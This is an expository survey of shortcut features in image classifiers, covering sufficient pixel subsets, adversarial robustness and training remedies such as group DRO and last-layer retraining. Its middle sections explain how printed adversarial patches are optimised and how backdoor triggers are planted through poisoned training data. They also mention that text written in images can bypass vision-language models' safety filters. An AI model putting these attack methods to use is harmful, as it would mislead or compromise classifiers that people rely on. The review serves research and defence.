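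If unreadable patterns come from the data, cleaning the data should remove them. Ilyas and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on a cleaned, "robust" version of CIFAR-10 resisted some attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while a network trained directly against adversarial examples kept 83.2% and 61.6%. They found that the network trained on cleaned pictures still relied on non-robust features. They explain that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust parts without learning the robust features they form.

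### Sufficient sets and changes that flip the decision

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves an exact connection between finding pixels that are sufficient for a decision and finding attacks that overturn it. The paper defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a class for every possible input that has those values. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other class. Under these definitions, every explanation and every counterexample assign different values to at least one feature they share. Otherwise, an input could match both, and the classifier would have to put it in two classes at once.

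*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) treats a later version of the theorem, which concerns a single picture, as a separate result. A set of pixels S is strictly sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever colours the other pixels take. If an attacker can change the decision by recolouring a set of pixels T, then T must share at least one pixel with S, because otherwise S would be unchanged and the decision would stay the same.

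The four-pixel model used earlier for the search algorithms illustrates this. Its full image has a logit of 3.5, and the decision holds as long as the confidence is at least 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. Suppose the worst colour for any pixel contributes −1. Recolouring A lowers the logit to −0.5, recolouring B lowers it to 0.5, and recolouring C lowers it to 2, so each change alone overturns the decision. D already contributes −1, so recolouring it cannot lower the logit. The strict explanation is therefore A, B and C.

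The theorem doesn't apply to subsets tested against a single baseline, which are the kind Carter and colleagues report. A and B pass that test, but an attacker can still change the decision by recolouring C in the full image and leaving A and B unchanged. This is possible because the test covers only one of the colours C could take, and the attacker can choose another.

The theorem also fails when the attacker can only mask pixels. In the ladybug photograph that Kelly and Chockler studied, a small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug", but with a few more pixels restored it answered "newt". An attacker who masks everything except this larger set changes the decision while leaving the whole sufficient set visible.

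Even the strict theorem tells us little about PGD, because a typical PGD perturbation changes nearly every pixel and so overlaps with any set of pixels. The theorem is more informative about attacks that change few pixels, and researchers use it mainly to compute explanations. Every strictly sufficient set must contain at least one of the pixels changed by each successful attack, so attacks that change few pixels narrow the search fastest. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses batches of sparse attacks to speed up the search in text classifiers.

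### Subset size and ease of attack

The theorem gives a reason to expect a network that can decide from a few dozen pixels to be hard to attack, although changing only those pixels may seem enough. If a picture contains several strictly sufficient sets with no pixels in common, the attacker has to change at least one pixel in each to change the network's decision. The smaller these sets are, the more of them a picture can contain.

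Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case with a network that told handwritten fives from sixes in black-and-white images. They let 20 pixels of one five vary and held the rest fixed. A single black pixel among the 20 guaranteed "five", so each sufficient set contained only one pixel, and an attacker had to turn all 20 white to get "six". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a small example of the reverse, a classifier with three features whose only sufficient set contains all three, so changing any one of them can overturn the decision.

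These examples use strict sufficiency, so they don't settle the matter for subsets tested against a baseline. Direct evidence would require measuring both subset size and resistance to attack in the same networks, which Carter and colleagues don't report doing. They did find meaningless-looking subsets in a network trained to withstand small perturbations, which suggests that a network can resist attack and still overinterpret, but they show only example pictures from that one network.

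A fair test would take many networks with similar accuracy, calibrate them and train them all on masked pictures, so that differences in subset size don't just reflect how well each network tolerates blank areas. Researchers would then find the smallest perturbation that fools each network on the same pictures, and check whether smaller perturbations fool the networks with smaller subsets. The test would also need to include patches, because a network that resists faint changes across the whole picture may still be fooled by a strong change in one place.

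### Printed patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility. Their patch is a small, conspicuous image that an attacker can print and put next to an object. In the best-known example, a banana with the patch beside it becomes a toaster to the classifier. To make one patch work in many scenes, their program looks for the patch p that maximises

E[log Pr(c | A(p, x, t, l))]

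Here c is the class the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotating or resizing it. E averages over many images, locations and transformations, so the result can't depend on any one of them.

The attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle, what else is in the scene or even the type of classifier. Making the patch requires access to the internals of some classifier, and Brown and colleagues used several at once to make the patch more likely to work on others. Anyone can then print a finished patch from the internet without knowing anything about neural networks. Later methods require less. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), PatchAttack needs no access to the internals and improves its patches by trial and error. DiAP needs no knowledge of the training data, though *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in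 Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that it did no better than the original patch when the attacker had access to the model.

Classifiers that add up local evidence help explain why one small area of an image can outweigh the rest. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, which scores small windows of an image separately and combines the scores without regard to where the windows are. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five predictions included the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With windows of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet.

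Suppose 40 windows of such a network show parts of a banana, and each adds 3 points to "banana", for a total of 120. A patch that fills only ten windows can change the answer to "toaster" if each of them adds 15 points to "toaster", for a total of 150. The network adds up the scores without checking whether the windows fit together, and a single window can score far higher than it would for any natural object. The patch works equally well anywhere in the picture, and an attacker can design it using only the scores for single windows.

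Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary deep networks make decisions in much the same way and owe their better accuracy mostly to fine-tuning. If so, a patch can work without exploiting a special weakness, because it adds more of the kind of evidence the network already counts. The faint perturbation in the linear model works by the same arithmetic but spreads the change over the whole picture.

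### Written labels

An attacker can fool CLIP with a handwritten label. In 2021, Goh and other researchers stuck such labels on objects, and CLIP classified each object as whatever the label named. They described this behaviour as "reading first, looking later", according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots. The attacker needs no gradients or computing, but has to know or guess that the system uses a model like CLIP, and which wrong answer would be useful.

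Words in a picture presumably often appear in its caption too, so reading them helps CLIP match pictures to captions during training. The 2021 researchers suggested that the effect might come from single units in the network that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph or a written word. Later work traced the effect to particular components near the end of the image encoder, which pass the content of the text to the final decision.

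Larger models are also vulnerable to misleading text in images. *Not What You Asked For* cites SCAM, a collection of real photographs containing such text, which reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. Conversational models often use CLIP to process images and inherit the weakness. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists attacks in which text bypasses these models' safety filters or diverts them from the user's goal. In July 2026, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* described the weakness as a risk for autonomous driving and reported that adjusting the components responsible, without retraining, substantially improved the answers of several recent models.

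Like rulers and source tags, a written label is something people can easily see but would not use to name the object. It also gives the attacker far more choice than a source tag, which leads to only one class, because the attacker can write the name of any class the model can predict.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a cue, called a trigger, by adding pictures that contain it to the training data under a label of the attacker's choice. The network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally on other pictures. Early triggers were digital patterns, but physical objects also work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. It assumes that the attacker can photograph people from the dataset wearing the trigger and can add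 pictures to every class.

Collecting such photographs is slow, so Wenger and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for them in existing datasets. They reasoned that datasets such as ImageNet already contain many pictures in which a common object appears alongside objects of several classes. Their method finds these common objects and the classes an attacker could target with them. Networks trained on the resulting datasets behaved like networks trained on photographs that researchers had taken themselves.

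"Natural" refers to where the pictures come from. The attacker still has to change labels in the training data and know which object to show the trained network. Wenger and Bhattacharjee don't claim that a network trained on the unaltered dataset already has the backdoor.

Ordinary objects can act as triggers in some networks that nobody has tampered with. Examples are the bird feeders that networks label "hummingbird" and the source tag that caused a Ferrari to be classified as a horse. An attacker who knows of such a cue can use it without access to the training process or the network's internals. If the dataset is public, anyone can look for objects that keep appearing with one class, then test a few photographs on the finished system. However, the attacker is limited to the links the dataset happens to contain, whereas a planted trigger can lead to any class.

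## Training methods that reduce reliance on irrelevant features

An attacker can exploit an irrelevant feature, such as a bird feeder or a source tag, only if the network uses it, so researchers have looked for ways to train networks not to use such features. The methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the irrelevant feature. Averaging several networks requires no such knowledge, while other methods require every training picture to be labeled for whether the feature is present.

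### Averaging several networks

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require knowing which irrelevant features a network relies on. The simpler one is ensembling, in which they trained five ResNet18s from different random initializations and averaged their logits for each image. The ensemble classified 96.07% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.17% for a single network. On distorted test images, its accuracy was 77.00%, compared with 75.08% for a single network. Training and running the ensemble takes five times as much computation.

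The ensemble also needed more pixels than its members did to reach a given confidence. Pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for another, so Carter and colleagues suggest that an ensemble becomes confident only when several independent signals are present. They count the need for more pixels as a reduction in overinterpretation.

Averaging could produce larger subsets even if no network used better features. Suppose each of five networks has its own set of 30 meaningless pixels and outputs a logit of 5 when they are present and 0 otherwise. One network alone reaches 99.3% confidence with its 30 pixels. In the ensemble, one set raises the average logit only to 1, or 73% confidence, and four sets raise it to 4, or 98.2%. The ensemble needs all 150 pixels to pass 99%, so its subset is five times as large but still contains only meaningless pixels.

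Calibration also enlarged the subsets without changing the networks' features, so subset size is poor evidence that a remedy has improved the features. Asking people to name the objects from the ensemble's subsets would be a better test, but Carter and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Dropping pixels at random

The second remedy is input dropout. During training, the program sets each pixel to the average colour with a probability of 20%, choosing new pixels every time. It does the same when it classifies test pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the small patterns behind overinterpretation. These are the accuracies without and with input dropout:

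| Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.52% / 91.02% | 95.17% / 94.15% | 93.69% / 91.09% |
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 69.44% / 75.46% | 75.08% / 80.35% | 74.14% / 80.43% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 83.98% / 81.88% | 88.89% / 86.28% | 86.23% / 81.00% |

Input dropout lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points on ordinary test images and raises it by five to six on distorted ones. Some of the distortions are noise, and missing pixels are also a kind of noise, so the gain may only come from training on noisy images. On CIFAR-10.1, which contains new photographs without added distortions, dropout lowered the accuracy of all three networks more than it did on the original test set. If dropout had made the networks rely less on the peculiarities of CIFAR-10, you would expect a smaller loss on the new photographs. But the two sets probably share many peculiarities,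 because researchers collected them in much the same way.

Sufficient subsets also grew with input dropout, and this growth is slightly better evidence. Training on images with missing pixels should help a network tolerate masking, which would normally make its subsets smaller. However, training with a fifth of the pixels missing is very different from classifying an image with 95% of them missing.

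Carter and colleagues recommend ensembles or input dropout for high-stakes uses, but they say that neither is a substitute for better training data.

### Training on random backgrounds

If the developer knows that backgrounds are the problem, the training pictures can be changed so that backgrounds no longer predict the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand, the version of ImageNet-9 with objects pasted onto random backgrounds. They compared it with one trained on the same number of original pictures:

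| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on Mixed-Rand | Trained on Mixed-Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95% | 73.23% | 75.01% |
| Background of the same class | 73.80% | 71.33% | 74.40% |
| Random background | 53.58% | 71.53% | 51.36% |
| Misleading background | 48.77% | 71.09% | 45.41% |
| Background only | 40.54% | 14.62% | 41.58% |

Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 18 points according to these figures, or by 17.3 according to the article's text. The background gap, which measures how much a matching background helps, fell from 20.2 points to about zero. None of the other methods that Xiao and colleagues tried had nearly as large an effect.

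The method appears to lower accuracy on original pictures by 12.7 points, but the last column suggests that most of this loss has little to do with the background. The network trained on Mixed-Same also learned from cut-out objects on new backgrounds, but from the right class. It lost 10.9 points on the originals while still relying heavily on backgrounds. Rough edges and odd combinations in the training pictures probably cause most of the loss, and giving up the background adds only about two points. Cleaner cut-outs, or a mixture of original and pasted pictures, might therefore make the loss much smaller.

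### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations by attacking it throughout training. It looks for the network settings θ that minimise

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the loss and the maximum is over every perturbation δ the attacker may use. In practice, a program runs several steps of PGD on each training picture and then trains the network on the result. With ten steps, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

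Adversarial training seems a promising remedy for overinterpretation because it discourages the network from using faint patterns that a small change can reverse. However, Carter and colleagues still found unreadable pixel subsets in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, though these may be less common or larger than in ordinary networks. Adversarial training covers changes of a few steps in each colour value, so a network can be stable under those changes and still respond strangely to a far larger one, such as masking 95% of a picture.

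Xiao and colleagues report that adversarial training didn't reduce the background gap either. Backgrounds such as grass and water are robust features, so the training doesn't penalize the network for using them.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can sort training pictures into groups if they can label the irrelevant feature in each one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network could get all 56 wrong and still classify 98.8% of the training pictures correctly.

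Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect such a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[L(θ, x, y)]

Here g is a group, such as waterbirds on land, and E_g is the average over its pictures. Researchers judge the result by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst:

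| Training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With the usual settings, group DRO can do no better than ordinary training. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits and few of the blond people are men, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A large network can memorise every training picture, including those in the smallest group. All the training losses are then close to zero, so no group has a high loss for group DRO to reduce. A strong penalty on large weights prevents this memorising and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 86.7%. The penalty doesn't help without group DRO. With ordinary training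 on Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%.

The main drawback is that someone has to know which feature is irrelevant and label it across the whole training set, which is impossible for scattered dots that nobody can see.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that an ordinary network often learns the relevant feature but gives it too little weight. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images where the background could conflict with the bird, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

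One remedy keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which turns features into class scores. The new layer is trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and the average fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The average falls because the background and the person's gender help predict the correct label on most pictures. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a network trained on ImageNet, and only the small set needs group labels.

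Kirichenko and colleagues also used the method to reduce reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9. They trained the new last layer on a mixture of original pictures and pictures with random backgrounds, and accuracy on the originals fell only slightly. The method was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer on pictures with the textures of paintings raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network.

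A new last layer can't use information that earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues also used joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, which pair a digit with another picture. They could usually recover the harder half from the network's features, but accuracy was not high when the digit always matched the label and the other half was a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore train the new classifier on features from all the layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

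### Penalising the use of the wrong pixels

Another approach is to mark the irrelevant part of each picture instead of labelling the whole picture. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual loss for each picture:

λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

A_d is 1 if a person has marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, p_k is the probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty increases with how much small changes to the marked pixels would affect the network's output.

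The penalty was tested on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A small network that scored 96% without the squares scored only 55% with them, and the paper reports that the penalty overcame the problem. A few annotations can be enough. In a set of tiny artificial pictures with two possible rules, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, switched the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training step included marked examples.

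The penalty acts on the saliency map, which can change while the classifier still relies on the irrelevant features. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied training methods that use such masks. The methods improved accuracy when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, but how far a method moved the map towards the features an expert had marked did not predict well how much accuracy improved. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the picture. For example, a difference between two scanners can affect the whole picture, including the pixels inside the lesion.

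*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) tries to find the irrelevant region automatically. It puts a trainable "lens" in front of the classifier that edits small parts of each picture to remove cues. When the ImageNet training pictures had artificial watermarks, the lens raised accuracy on clean test pictures from 52.4% to 61.0%. When there was no cue to remove, it lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1%. In tests with a coloured dot, the lens worked best when it was set to edit roughly the same share of the picture as the dot covered. A developer who doesn't know the cue would have to guess that share.

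Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output its answer along with a small set of pixels sufficient for it to reach that answer. This avoids a slow search for such a set afterwards. But the pixels only have to be sufficient for the network, so they can be as meaningless to a person as the subsets that Carter and colleagues found. The method may make overinterpretation easier to notice without reducing it.

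### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

Most of these tests involve one irrelevant feature, but real photographs contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found a new irrelevant feature in ImageNet, a Chinese watermark across the middle of many training pictures in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes). The watermark names a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have the watermark.

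Adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models tested was 10.7 points. On pictures of cartons, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 40 points. A large CLIP model trained on two billion captioned images lost 3.6 points overall and gained 16 on cartons, and its training data also contains watermarked boxes.

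The watermark cut the ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised the average probability of "carton" by only 7.6. Most of the new errors must therefore be predictions of other classes, perhaps because writing across the middle of a picture makes any object harder to recognise. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut than the overall drop, because covering a box with writing shouldn't make it easier to identify.

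### When removing one cue leaves another

To study several cues under control, Li and colleagues made UrbanCars. Each picture shows a city car or a country car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows ordinary accuracy and how many points it falls when one or both cues mislead:

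| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO has labels for only one cue, the accuracy drop from the other more than doubles. Methods that guess the groups do no better. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the first one's mistakes. Networks learn the background first and the object later, so the result depends on when the first network's training stops. After one pass through the data, JTT reduced the drop from backgrounds and increased the drop from objects, and after two passes it did the reverse.

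Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background. A small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The developer must know all the irrelevant cues in advance and be able to alter them, but doesn't need to label them.

They report the same trade-off on ImageNet, but the evidence there is much weaker. Training on random backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.19 to 4.67 points but increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

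Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a simple mathematical account of the trade-off. In this linear model, each feature has a strength. The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right class, subtracts those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is above zero. Suppose a bird has a strength of 2, its background 3 and a watermark 1.5:

| Cue removed by training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
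|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Watermark | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Background | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without any remedy, the watermark and the bird together outweigh a misleading background (2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5). Once the watermark is removed, the classifier gets those pictures wrong, though it relies on the background no more than before. The gap for the second cue can therefore widen without the network using that cue more, although Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as increased use. In this model, removing a cue never lowers the worst-group accuracy, and removing the strongest cue may be enough, as it is here.

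The UrbanCars results fit this account fairly well, since group DRO with one set of labels reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues misled. Alavi also tested the account on Waterbirds with an added watermark. Training a ResNet-50 on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the training removed both cues. Results for a version of CLIP also changed in the predicted direction.

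### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these tests to transformers, which also learn several cues at once. *MiMu* (2025) trained transformers on ImageNet-9 with both background and watermark cues, and found that they relied more on backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) intervenes at one layer of a trained network to correct how the network uses a cue. On UrbanCars, this worked better for backgrounds than for the second object. The best layer varied between datasets and architectures, so a developer has to choose it for each case.

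Alavi's comparison from November 2026 is the most useful guide to the relative strength of the methods, because every method used the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
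| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Edits by a generative program | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits, which swap the background or object and change nothing else, give the best results. They are possible only because researchers assembled the images in the composite datasets from separate parts. For ordinary photographs, a developer would need a generative model, whose edits often fail. Even on the composite datasets, only 14% to 43% of the model's accepted edits changed the background to the other kind.

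Edits that damage the object can also make a network rely more on irrelevant features. In the Waterbirds test with the watermark, Alavi trained a network on pictures with swapped backgrounds, replacing the bird in 5% of them with one of the wrong class but keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network had learned to rely on the watermark over the bird, because the watermark still matched the label when the bird didn't.

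Last-layer retraining does well in the table partly because the network had already learned useful features from ImageNet. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures containing four artificial cues. Retraining only its last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

Alavi's program can also suggest which cues to edit. It compares pictures the network misclassifies with those it classifies correctly and confidently, uses a vision-language model to describe both sets, and tests whether editing the differences changes the network's output. It identified the background in Waterbirds and both cues in UrbanCars. It can suggest only cues that a caption can describe, so it would miss the fifty scattered pixels that are enough for a CIFAR-10 network to classify an image.
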